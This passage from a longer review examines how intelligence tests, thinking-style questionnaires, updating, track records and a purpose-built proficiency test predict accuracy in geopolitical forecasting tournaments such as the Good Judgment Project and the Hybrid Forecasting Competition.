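The 0.31 for traits is what two unrelated predictors would give if each correlated 0.22 with accuracy, since their squared correlations add up (0.22² + 0.22² ≈ 0.31²). Open-mindedness added almost nothing to intelligence and knowledge. Adding traits to everything else the researchers knew about a forecaster raised the share of variance explained from 34% to 41%. All these figures are somewhat too high because the researchers tested the predictions on the same people they had fitted them to.

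### Thinking style without integrative complexity

The battery did not measure integrative complexity at all. Nobody scored what the forecasters wrote. The only measures of thinking style were self-report questionnaires.

Questionnaire scores were only weakly related to accuracy. Actively open-minded thinking correlated 0.10 with accuracy, and was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the researchers controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teams. Being a fox correlated almost as strongly, at 0.09, but the researchers describe only open-mindedness as a significant predictor. They also seem to have described the fox question incorrectly. They say it was a single question with five possible answers, but the scores in their table run from 1.9 to 6, which is impossible for such a question.

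This could be because thinking style matters little for forecasting, or because people judge their own thinking style poorly. Most people rated themselves as highly open-minded, with an average score of 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7. We can't tell from these results whether forecasters who weigh several perspectives and connect them are more accurate.

### Updating as a route from intelligence to accuracy

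Intelligent forecasters might be more accurate because they make better estimates, or because they revise them more often. Mellers, Stone and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a structural equation model, which fits several regressions at once and lets one variable affect another both directly and through a third. The model treats intelligence as a single unobserved variable that each of the four tests measures with some error.

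In the fitted model, one unit more of intelligence goes with 0.34 units more updating, and one unit more updating goes with 0.35 units more accuracy. The indirect relationship between intelligence and accuracy, through updating, is the product of these two numbers, 0.12. The direct relationship is 0.24, so updating accounts for about a third of the total of 0.36. The model measures intelligence on its own scale, so these numbers aren't correlations. In a separate mediation analysis, the share was also a third (0.18 of 0.54). Updating also accounted for part of the effects of political knowledge and of working in a team.

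When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, as expected, but the other associations stayed strong. This supports the direct route, since more intelligent people already had better estimates before they revised anything.

The model fits the data well, and its coefficients stayed similar when the researchers refitted it on different subsets of questions and people. But a good fit only means that the proposed causes are compatible with the observed correlations, and other causes could be too. The GJP assigned teams and training at random, but not intelligence or updating.

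Interest in the task could plausibly explain some of the link between intelligence and accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues suggest that more knowledgeable and intelligent people might have enjoyed forecasting more and so worked harder at it. They also suggest that engaged forecasters might have learned more about politics during the tournament, which would reverse the causal direction for knowledge. Forecasting couldn't have raised scores on an intelligence test taken beforehand, but something else could have raised both the scores and accuracy. People who spent longer on the Raven's puzzles were also better forecasters (a correlation of 0.12), so the puzzles may have partly measured patience.

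Part of the correlation between updating and accuracy also comes from the way the scoring works. Suppose two people both put the chance that Assad will stay in power through January 2012 at 80% in November, and one of them raises it to 98% in the last week of January. The one who doesn't update gets a Brier score of 0.08. The one who does gets 0.08 for the first forecast and 0.0008 for the second, an average of about 0.04 if the two count equally. This better score is little evidence of foresight, because by late January anyone could see that Assad was likely to last another week.

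The number of forecasts per question is also a crude measure of updating, because it counts a person who enters the same probability twice as having updated. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe later work that separates how often people change a forecast, how far they move it and how often they confirm it. They stress that the known relationships between such measures and skill are correlational, which makes them more useful to organizers looking for good forecasters than to forecasters trying to improve.

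### Early and late questions

Psychologists disagree about how much intelligence matters once people have practiced a skill. Some think that top performers, such as chess grandmasters, need exceptional ability. Others, following the psychologist Anders Ericsson, think that once ability passes a moderately high threshold, performance depends on long, deliberate practice. Mellers, Stone and colleagues reasoned that if practice levels out differences in ability, intelligence should predict accuracy better at the start of the tournament than at the end.

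Raven's scores correlated 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.01), and it was similar when the researchers compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions. Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the true drop could be quite small or nearly complete.

Practice is one explanation, but much else changed between the first questions and the last. The questions were different, and good reasoning may help less on some kinds, such as those where the status quo holds. Between the two years, the GJP also closed some experimental conditions and moved people out of them, some into teams. Team members could read each other's arguments and forecasts, so a less able member could do well by listening to the others. That would weaken the link between a person's own test score and their accuracy even if nobody had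 become more skilled.

Noise in the late scores can't fully explain the drop. If noise alone had lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.10, accuracy on the last 50 questions would have been only about a fifth as reliable as accuracy on the first 50. That seems unlikely, given the lasting gap between the best and worst forecasters that the same researchers found over the full two years.

A better test would have newcomers and veterans answer the same questions at the same time. The later years of the tournament come close to this.

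### Ability and practice over four years

Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analyzed all four years of the tournament, mainly to see whether probability training worked. They excluded everyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer in a given year, leaving between 182 and 348 people for their analyses of individual differences. To measure cognitive ability, they put scores on Raven's matrices, the CRT and a numeracy test on the same scale and added them together.

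Ability alone accounted for 6%, 4%, 6% and 5% of the variance in accuracy in the four years. These percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.24, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.22, so the figure of 0.22 from the first two years held up in the third and fourth. This isn't an independent replication, because the people and questions in the first two years overlap with those in the earlier analysis. But if practice were wiping out the advantage of ability, one would expect the correlations to fall over time, and they didn't.

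Scores on Raven's matrices significantly predicted accuracy only in the first two years. Their coefficient was 0.02 in the first year, 0.01 in the second, 0.00 in the third and 0.01 in the fourth. The CRT and numeracy predicted accuracy in every year. Chang and colleagues write that numeracy was not predictive, but their own results contradict this. Skill at unfamiliar puzzles may help most while forecasting is unfamiliar, and care and comfort with numbers may keep helping after that. But the GJP also moved its best performers out of the ordinary conditions every year, which narrowed the range of performance among those who remained, and many of the forecasters in the third and fourth years were new.

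Experience alone didn't make people more accurate. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged a Brier score of 0.39. In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, averaging 0.36 to the newcomers' 0.33. The veterans' scores would have been somewhat better if the GJP hadn't moved the top performers to elite teams. Still, if a year of forecasting barely improves people's accuracy, it's hard to see how it could have evened out their differences in ability.

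Accuracy did correlate with "targeted practice", which Chang and colleagues define as the average number of forecasts a person makes per question. Mellers, Stone and colleagues interpret the same behavior as belief updating, and the same doubts apply to both interpretations. People who revise often may be more interested, and they get credit for forecasts made late, when the answer is clearer.

When Chang and colleagues put ability, training and practice into one model, each was significant in all four years. Together with actively open-minded thinking and grit (a questionnaire measure of perseverance), which added little, they accounted for 10% to 20% of the variance. The researchers had expected more able people to benefit more from training and from practice, but found no lasting sign of either. In the first year, more able people gained slightly less from one of the two kinds of training,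 but this didn't recur. Ability and practice therefore seem to contribute largely separately. The coefficient for ability hardly changed when practice entered the model, which suggests that less of the effect of ability works through updating than the third estimated earlier. However, the published coefficients are around 0.03 and given to only two decimals, so rounding could easily hide a drop of a third.

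Training improved accuracy more than a one-standard-deviation advantage in ability. People who had up to an hour of training beat untrained people by 0.07 to 0.15 in standardized Brier score, depending on the year. People one standard deviation above average in ability beat the average person by about 0.06.

### The superforecasters' test scores

The GJP chose its superforecasters for accuracy alone, so their test scores are another way to see how much intelligence matters among the best forecasters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, a summary of the GJP's research, superforecasters scored higher than other forecasters on several measures of fluid and crystallized intelligence. They were also more competitive, had a stronger desire to be the best, and were more willing to change their minds when they saw new evidence.

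The summary doesn't give the size of the gap in intelligence between superforecasters and other forecasters, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. The top 2% of forecasters are, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations more accurate than the mean. Since the correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy is 0.23, their expected Raven's score is about 0.23 × 2.4, or 0.55, standard deviations above the mean. That is roughly 9.9 puzzles out of 12, compared with 8.6 for the average forecaster and 7.1 for the Toronto students. The superforecasters' actual average could differ. If the estimate is about right, some 30% of ordinary forecasters would outscore the average superforecaster, and the gap between students and ordinary forecasters is at least as large as the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The gap between the general public and ordinary forecasters is presumably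 larger still, since university students do better on such tests than most people.

By the same arithmetic, an intelligence test can't simply replace a tournament. People chosen for scoring in the top 2% on Raven's would be only a little over half a standard deviation more accurate than the average forecaster, while people chosen for being in the top 2% on accuracy start out about 2.4 standard deviations ahead. Luck accounts for some of that lead, but far from all of it.

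In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues attribute the superforecasters' success to four factors that reinforce each other: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation and commitment, and a stimulating environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

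One skill specific to the task is making fine distinctions between probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that rounding superforecasters' estimates to the nearest 10 percentage points made the estimates significantly less accurate. The difference between an estimate of 63% and one of 60% was therefore, on the whole, informative. The same chapter describes superforecasters as more inclined to a secular view of the world, in which their beliefs are propositions to test and coincidences are not due to fate.

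In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that superforecasters also did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of consistency, discrimination and coherence (whether a person's judgments fit together logically). This fits with their higher intelligence scores. But they took these tests after taking part in the tournament, and some had also received training and worked in elite teams, so the results can't show how much of the advantage they had beforehand.

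## Repeating the test with new forecasters, and comparing it with a track record

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) volunteers were mostly well-educated American men with an interest in forecasting, so the link between their test scores and their accuracy might not hold for other people. Researchers could test the link with new people and new questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), IARPA's follow-up tournament of 2018 and 2019. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) gave ability tests to forecasters in both seasons and reported in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that the scores again predicted accuracy weakly. They also measured how useful such scores are once forecasters have a track record.

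### Volunteers in 2018, paid workers in 2019

Three research groups competed in the HFC. Forecasters were randomly assigned to them, so no group could do well just by recruiting better people, as a group could in the earlier tournament. Himmelstein and colleagues belonged to one of the groups.

The participants in the first season were unpaid volunteers. Of the 1,939 who took about 51 minutes of tests, 1,380 never made a forecast. The main analysis covers the 326 who made at least five forecasts. They could choose among 188 questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election or what gold would cost on a given day, and they answered 14 on average.

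The second season had 398 questions and 547 forecasters, who were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to make at least five forecasts in a weekly session to be paid for it. They answered 55 questions on average, and their effort varied much less than the volunteers' had.

The first battery had 106 items. It measured intelligence with 11 matrix puzzles similar to Raven's, nine number series, the four-item Berlin Numeracy Test and a six-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). It also included questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition (the willingness to think hard), and a 50-item quiz on political knowledge. People rated their confidence in each quiz answer so the researchers could measure overconfidence. The second battery had only 36 items: the number series, the numeracy test, the questionnaire on open-mindedness and a 15-item quiz. Neither battery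 measured integrative complexity, and the GJP's battery hadn't either.

About 41% of the questions had ordered answers, such as price ranges. For these, the researchers used a version of the Brier score that gives a smaller penalty for favoring an answer next to the correct one than for favoring a distant one. They then converted all scores to a scale on which very large errors count for less, and standardized them within each question.

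### The correlations in both seasons

| Measure | Correlation, 2018 | Reliability, 2018 | Correlation, 2019 | Reliability, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.20 | 0.80 | | |
| Number series | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.15 | 0.56 | | |
| Intelligence tests combined | 0.20 | | | |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
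| Need for cognition | 0.15 | 0.85 | | |
| Political knowledge | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Less overconfidence in the quiz | 0.15 | | 0.14 | |
| Education | 0.13 | | −0.03 | |

The correlation of 0.20 for the combined intelligence tests is close to the 0.22 that Mellers and colleagues found in the GJP. But matrix puzzles, which had predicted accuracy best in the GJP, did worse than the CRT in the HFC. When Himmelstein and colleagues also adjusted for how early people made their forecasts, the correlation for matrix puzzles fell to about 0.10, while the CRT's stayed at 0.20 to 0.22. The matrix test was fairly noisy, which explains part of the gap. Still, the HFC results give little support to the idea that the most abstract, number-free reasoning test is the best guide to forecasting skill. Himmelstein and colleagues recommend that organizers who test forecasters concentrate on numerical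 reasoning.

Number series and numeracy predicted accuracy about twice as well among the paid workers as among the volunteers. One reason is that the workers answered more questions, so their accuracy scores were less noisy. Scores on two halves of the questions correlated at 0.36 for the volunteers and 0.54 for the workers, which implies reliabilities of about 0.53 and 0.70 for the full sets. That difference alone would raise a correlation of 0.15 only to about 0.17. The workers may also have varied more in ability, and their more even effort may have made those differences clearer. Chance could account for some of the rest, since each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1.

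The results for open-mindedness and knowledge in the second season are hard to interpret. The open-mindedness questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.24 among the paid workers, compared with 0.64 in the first season, so a correlation of zero doesn't show that open-mindedness is useless. The short political quiz had a reliability of zero, yet its scores correlated 0.10 with accuracy. The estimate may understate the reliability of a quiz about unrelated facts, or the correlation could be a fluke.

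### The share of differences that traits account for

Himmelstein and colleagues also put all the measures into one model to predict the accuracy of each forecast. The model estimates each forecaster's average accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and the time left until they closed. Test scores and background (age, gender and education), which the researchers knew before the participants made any forecasts, accounted for 14% of the variance in these averages (R-squared) among the volunteers in the first season and 11% among the paid workers in the second.

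These figures are similar in size to the 10% of variance that traits accounted for in the GJP, but they measure something different. The GJP figure is a share of the variance in observed scores, which includes luck. The HFC model tries to separate luck from lasting differences between people, and its figures are shares of the variance in those lasting differences only. Much of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts depends on the question and the date, so an R-squared of 0.14 doesn't mean that traits account for 14% of that variation.

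The researchers used dominance analysis to divide the credit among the traits, which overlap. Suppose intelligence alone accounts for 6% of the variance, education alone for 8%, and both together for only 10%. Intelligence then adds 6 points if it enters the model first and 2 if it enters after education, for an average of 4. Education adds 8 or 4, for an average of 6. The two averages add up to the full 10%. Dominance analysis does this for every possible combination of predictors.

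In the first season, education accounted for 44% of the variance the model explained, intelligence for 21% and cognitive style (open-mindedness and need for cognition) for 19%. Education's large share is surprising, since it correlated less with accuracy than intelligence did. The model uses every forecast, so very active people probably influence it more than they influence the simple correlations. Education, age and gender together made up about half of the model's R-squared of 0.14, so the tests accounted for only about 7% of the variance between volunteers.

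In the second season, intelligence received 56% of the credit, cognitive style 27%, age 13% and education nothing. Himmelstein and colleagues attribute the change for education to the sample. Only 11% of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree, and education can't explain much of the difference between people who nearly all have a similar level of it. The 27% for cognitive style is hard to believe, because its only measure that season was the open-mindedness questionnaire, whose correlation with accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.04. A trait with a correlation near zero can sometimes contribute in combination with others, but rarely this much, and the researchers don't explain the result.

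### Results from other studies

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and other measures from 16 manuscripts. The median was 0.23, or 0.20 without the measures based on past accuracy. Most of the correlations for tests of fluid intelligence were between 0.15 and 0.30. The lowest was 0.09, for the GJP's numeracy questions, which were too easy. The highest was 0.34, for number series in a 2021 study by Budescu and colleagues. Correlations for questionnaires on thinking style were mostly between 0.00 and 0.15. Tetlock's 2005 study of experts was an exception, with foxes' stated probabilities matching the frequency of events better than hedgehogs' did (a correlation of 0.35). The GJP and HFC data show no similar result.

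This is less evidence than it seems, because all the correlations for fluid intelligence come from four groups of forecasters: the GJP's, the two HFC groups and the one in the 2021 study. The researchers also overlap, since Atanasov worked on both tournaments.

Atanasov and Himmelstein added a new analysis of 515 GJP forecasters who had worked alone over four seasons. For the 409 with test scores, a combination of Raven's matrices, the CRT, the Berlin Numeracy Test and a commercial test of abstract reasoning had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy. The two free tests, the CRT and the Berlin test, did just as well on their own (0.28). Both figures are a little higher than the 0.22 from the first two years of the GJP, possibly because people who work alone can't rely on the judgment of more able teammates. Self-rated expertise did not correlate with accuracy (0.00), and people who described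 themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate (−0.13).

The clearest exception to the pattern is *Predicting progress*, a preprint about a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends in global welfare, such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations. Fluid intelligence had "limited predictive power", but intellectual humility, meaning recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, consistently predicted accuracy, especially in volatile areas. More humble people updated their forecasts more often and judged their own uncertainty better.

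How far this contradicts the GJP and HFC depends on the size of the correlation, since a correlation of 0.20 could fairly be called limited too. The task was also different. Forecasting a slow trend such as carbon dioxide may depend mostly on extending the past and admitting a margin of error, which most educated people can do if they choose to. But the humility result is a reason not to dismiss thinking styles because of the GJP and HFC questionnaires, some of which were unreliable.

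### The cold start problem

Past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy. But nobody has a record at the start of a tournament, and it takes months for enough questions to close, whereas test scores are available on the first day. Researchers call this early lack of records the cold start problem, a term borrowed from product recommendation systems, which have no data on new customers. It mattered in the HFC because each season lasted only six to eight months, so the research groups had to work out quickly whom to trust.

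To see how long this advantage lasts, Himmelstein and colleagues sorted the questions by closing date. In the first season, they calculated each person's track record after every 10 closed questions, up to 80, and each time used it together with traits to predict accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. They did the same in the second season after every 20 questions, up to 200.

In both seasons, past performance accounted for more of the variance than traits did after as few as 20 questions, when the average volunteer had made 36 forecasts and the average paid worker only nine. The share of variance that the full model accounted for kept growing as more questions closed, reaching 0.57 after 80 questions in the first season and 0.53 after 200 in the second. After 80 questions in the second season it was 0.35, but the paid workers had made an average of only 34 forecasts by then, compared with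 the volunteers' 203.

"Past performance" in this analysis includes activity as well as accuracy. Until about 40 questions had closed in the first season, the best predictor was the number of forecasts a volunteer had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. Among the paid workers, whose effort varied less, accuracy was the best predictor as soon as it was available. The 20-question threshold also slightly favors track records. In the first season, adding past performance did not clearly improve the model until 60 questions had closed, as judged by a statistic that penalizes extra complexity.

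The values of 0.57 and 0.53 also depend on a sophisticated way of measuring skill, which allows for late forecasts being easier. The researchers compared three methods:

- The simple method takes the average of a person's standardized scores and ignores timing.
- The hierarchical method estimates each person's average after adjusting for the time left on each question.
- Item response theory, which test designers use for exams, also adjusts for time and gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

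The full model accounted for 34% and 41% of the variance in the two seasons with the simple method, and 41% and 48% with the hierarchical method. So part of what looks like unpredictability in forecasters comes from poor measurement of their past performance.

A stricter check is to fit the model on some questions and use it to predict people's accuracy on others. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

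| Information used | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Track record, simple method | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Track record, hierarchical method | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Track record, item response theory | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Traits and track record (item response theory) | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Adding traits to a good track record didn't improve the predictions. The correlation of 0.22 for traits means they explained about 5% of the variance, well below the 14% that the earlier model explained. Part of the gap comes from noise in the accuracy scores that the model predicted, and part probably comes from fitting and testing the earlier model on the same forecasts, which makes any model look better than it is.

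### Weighting a crowd by traits or by track record

Tournament organizers usually want one combined forecast and can improve it by giving some people more weight than others. Himmelstein and colleagues ranked forecasters by predicted skill, weighted them by rank, and compared the Brier scores of the combined forecasts (lower is better) on questions they had set aside.

| Weights based on | Brier score, first season | Brier score, second season |
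|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone counts equally) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Traits only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Track record only | 0.238 to 0.251 | 0.323 to 0.324 |
| Traits and track record | 0.236 to 0.242 | 0.325 |

Weighting by traits lowered the crowd's error by about 12% in the first season, as much as the best track record did. In the second season it lowered the error by about 2%, while track records lowered it by nearly 5%.

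Traits did surprisingly well here, given how much better track records predict individual accuracy. Averaging already cancels many individual errors, so a crowd gains mostly from giving less weight to its poor forecasters, and a rough measure may be enough to find many of them. However, the researchers used questions that had already closed to decide how much weight to give each trait, so an organizer starting from nothing would have to borrow weights from an earlier tournament. The results for education suggest that borrowed weights can go wrong, because weights that suited the volunteers would have favored more educated paid workers with no benefit.

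*A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about weighting in general. In the study, 129 research teams submitted methods for combining forecasts by 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sports. Almost no feature of the methods consistently explained which were more accurate. The main exception was that methods using past outcomes, typically to calculate people's earlier errors, tended to be more accurate in politics and climate. This supports weighting by track record for the kind of question that the GJP and HFC asked, but the study didn't directly test weighting by intelligence.

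### Other early signals

Like intelligence tests, agreement with the crowd can be measured before any question closes. The crowd's average is usually more accurate than most individuals, so an organizer can score people against it. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 70% chance. Someone who says 80% will get a Brier score of 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, so their expected score is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.44. Someone who says 20% has an expected score of 0.92.

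In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho tried this with 175 people who forecast the same events five times. Expected scores had a correlation of 0.66 with actual scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein, describing the same study, add that expected scores on some questions had an average correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on the others. The method worked mainly by screening out people who make large errors, and it can't recognize someone who is right when the crowd is wrong.

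In the GJP data, the closeness of people's initial forecasts to the crowd's had a correlation of 0.52 with their accuracy on other questions, about twice the correlation for intelligence. Atanasov and Himmelstein then used a type of regression that drops predictors that improve its predictions too little. When the regression left out past accuracy, forecasters who were one standard deviation closer to the crowd had standardized Brier scores that were better by 0.10 to 0.14, while those who were one standard deviation more intelligent had scores that were better by about 0.01 or less. When past accuracy was included, the regression dropped intelligence.

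Intelligence may still affect accuracy. If intelligent people make more sensible initial forecasts, their forecasts will be closer to the crowd's, and the regression will attribute the benefit to closeness instead of intelligence. But an organizer who already has everyone's initial forecasts learns very little more from an intelligence test.

Organizers could also have forecasters rate how convincing each other's reasons are, but this would be impractical in a large tournament, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Researchers have built *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test for finding good forecasters. It measures more specific skills than general intelligence tests do.

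The usefulness of these tests depends on how long it takes forecasters to build track records. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a company that asks its employees to forecast sales and launch dates. These questions close within weeks or months, so track records build up quickly, and employment rules may restrict intelligence tests anyway. Their contrasting example is a public tournament on existential risk, where some questions could stay open for a hundred years. If thousands of people apply and the organizers can afford to pay only some of them, intelligence tests could help decide whom to admit.

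## Short tests built to predict forecasting accuracy

Raven's matrices and number series, which were not designed to find good forecasters, had correlations with accuracy no higher than 0.30 in the Good Judgment Project (GJP) and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Mark Himmelstein, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute designed a one-hour test to predict forecasting accuracy, combining cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. In the newest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which first appeared in November 2024, they report that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The cognitive tasks alone explain 40% or somewhat more, compared with about 5% for intelligence tests in the GJP, though much of that gap probably comes from differences in the people and the questions.

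### The main study

The researchers first tried out far more tests than would fit into an hour. They ran a pilot with 170 people, then a main study in which 1,194 participants answered seven online surveys about a week apart. Five of the surveys contained forecasting questions, and the cognitive tests presumably filled the other two. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues analyzed data from 1,147 participants. Of these participants, 64.5% were women, a much larger share than in the GJP, and the average age was 43.

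The battery produced 20 scores. Some came from familiar tests, including matrices like Raven's, number series, the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), the Berlin Numeracy Test and the Shipley test of general intelligence, which has vocabulary and abstraction parts. Others measured how well people read graphs, or whether the probabilities they gave to related statements were consistent. The battery also included Leapfrog, a game in which two options keep overtaking each other in value and the player has to decide when to stop collecting from one and check the other.

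The 36 forecasting questions were about quantities that change over time. One asked for the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024, and another for the 12-month change in US food prices that May. Participants answered each question with five quantiles, the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below.

The researchers score the five values with the S-score, for which lower is better. The penalty for each value is its distance from the outcome multiplied by a weight. For example, if a forecaster's 95% value is 100 rubles and the dollar closes at 95, the distance of 5 gets a weight of 0.05, and the penalty is 0.25. If the dollar closes at 105, the weight is 0.95 and the penalty is 4.75, because the forecaster had called such a high value very unlikely. Like the Brier score, the S-score rewards honest answers.

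An organizer can give the test to one person at a time, without others answering the same questions that week, because the researchers compare the answers with past forecasts. Scoring the forecasts still requires waiting a month or more for the events to happen, while the cognitive scores are available immediately.

### What the 75% covers

The 75% is for the whole test, including the forecasting questions, so it largely reflects the fact that people who forecast well on some questions also do well on similar ones. An article in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that an earlier version of the whole test explained more than 60% of the variance, and its cognitive tasks alone roughly 40%.

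Zhu and colleagues predicted accuracy from forecasts alone. People's scores on 18 questions in the three middle forecasting surveys explained 66% of the variance in their accuracy on the questions in the first and last surveys. Adding the cognitive tasks to a short track record may therefore explain only about nine percentage points more of the variance. This comparison is rough because the final test may use fewer questions than the study did.

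The figure also depends heavily on how people give their forecasts. The same participants answered the same questions a second way, by dividing 100% among five ranges, which for the dollar ran from below 80 rubles to 95 rubles or more.

| | Five values | Probabilities for five ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of six questions | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between scores in the first and last surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
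| Variance in accuracy explained by other questions | 66% | 17% |

Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasters to find out why probability forecasts are worse at revealing skill. When a quantity ends up about where people expect, almost everyone gets a similar, good score, so the question hardly separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. When it ends up far away, the only people with perfect scores are poor forecasters who put extreme probabilities on an unlikely range and got lucky. The GJP and the HFC asked for probabilities, so we shouldn't expect the test to explain 75% of the variance in a tournament like theirs.

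However, when asked for five values, some participants entered them in descending order, or made them rise and then fall like a bell curve, neither of which makes sense as an answer. The later version of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* confirms that such errors were more frequent in this format. Anyone who misunderstood the instructions would score badly in survey after survey, however much they knew about the ruble. This would make accuracy look more stable than it is. It would also raise the correlation with the cognitive tests, because people who misread one set of instructions probably misread others.

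A rough calculation makes this explanation more plausible. A test can't explain more of the variance in a score than the score's reliability. The correlation of 0.58 between the first and last surveys implies that the two together have a reliability of about 0.73. If the 75% refers to this outcome, the test captures practically everything about a person that carries over from one set of questions to another. An hour of testing probably doesn't capture all of forecasting skill, but it could easily capture most of what makes someone bad at this type of question.

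### Coins and urns

Two of the tasks in the battery are about probability. One tests denominator neglect, the tendency to judge a chance by the number of winning cases and ignore the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery*, free software that lets other researchers run the tasks, people choose between a small lottery of 10 coins and a large one of 400. If one of the 10 coins is gold and 24 of the 400 are, the small lottery gives a 10% chance of a gold coin and the large one 6%, but 24 gold coins look more promising than one. People get five seconds per choice. In half of the 48 choices, the lottery with more gold coins is the worse one. In the hardest choices, the chances differ by one percentage point, such as 1 in 10 against 36 in 400.

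The researchers write that "base rate sensitivity" predicts accuracy. No test in the battery has that name, so they probably mean denominator neglect, at least in part. A base rate is how often something happens, a count divided by a total. To estimate how often autocrats fall after mass protests, a forecaster who remembers five who fell also needs to know how many survived.

The Bayesian updating task measures how well people revise a probability when they get new evidence. One urn holds 70 blue balls and 30 of another color, and a second urn holds 30 blue and 70 of the other color. The computer draws balls from one of the urns, one at a time, and puts each back before the next draw. After every draw, participants judge which urn the balls are coming from.

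If both urns are equally likely at the start, the chance that the balls come from the mostly blue one is 50%. The first ball is blue 70% of the time with the mostly blue urn and 30% of the time with the other, so drawing a blue ball raises the chance to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 70%. A second blue ball raises it to 0.7 × 0.7/(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 84%. If the third ball is the other color, it cancels one of the blue ones, and the chance falls back to 70%. Some rounds use urns with 60 and 40 blue balls, where the first blue ball raises the chance only to 60%, so people also have to notice how strong the evidence is.

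In a harder version, they give the probability that the next ball will be blue. After two blue balls this is 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 64%. It's lower than 70% because the balls may be coming from the other urn.

Forecasters face the same problem when, for example, a Syrian general defects. They have to judge how much more likely a defection would be if the government were about to fall than if it were stable, and adjust their estimate accordingly. But real evidence rarely comes with known percentages, so someone who solves urn problems perfectly could still misjudge what a defection means.

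### Beyond general intelligence

Himmelstein and colleagues report that base rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predict forecasting accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. Of two people who score equally on those measures, the one who is better with probabilities tends to be the better forecaster.

The new tasks overlap a lot with the old ones, which is one reason for caution. In the pilot, one version of the denominator neglect task correlated 0.58 with the matrices and 0.66 with the CRT. The two versions of the Bayesian task correlated 0.45 and 0.48 with the matrices. Intelligence tests are noisy, so controlling for them removes only part of the influence of intelligence. If two people have the same score on the matrices, the one who does better on denominator neglect is probably slightly more intelligent. Some of what looks like a separate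 ability could therefore be intelligence that the matrices didn't measure.

But there is independent evidence that specific skills matter. In the GJP, an hour of training in probability improved accuracy, and the training is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent. If learning to reason with probabilities helps forecasters, people who already do it well should have an advantage. The finding about base rates and Bayesian reasoning is therefore unsurprising, though its exact size is uncertain.

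### Superforecasters' scores

Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile. If the test had nothing to do with their skill, only a quarter would have. Assuming their scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as everyone else's, the average superforecaster scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the average test-taker.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to join a forecasting team, and 20 of them are as good as superforecasters. Keeping the top quarter of scorers leaves 250 people, including about 13 of the 20. This saves the organizer a lot of work but loses about seven of the best applicants. Only about one in 19 of those left is as good as a superforecaster, so the organizer still needs a tournament or something similar to find them. Applicants can also practice the tasks beforehand with the public software, which could spoil the test for hiring,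 just as fame has spoiled the bat-and-ball problem.

Himmelstein and colleagues also found that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. That share is surprisingly large, since the GJP gave the title to only about 2% of its forecasters. The type of question may be the reason. Someone forecasting an exchange rate can do well by starting from the current value and allowing for a normal amount of movement, and there is little to gain beyond that. On the GJP's questions, superforecasters could gain more of an advantage by following the news and revising their estimates.

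The newsletter article reports that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the elite ones, and suggests that it may miss whatever separates the best from the competent. The forecasts are consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues found that people who did well in the middle surveys had very similar scores in the first and last surveys, while the scores of those who did badly varied widely.

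### Estimating ability with an item response model

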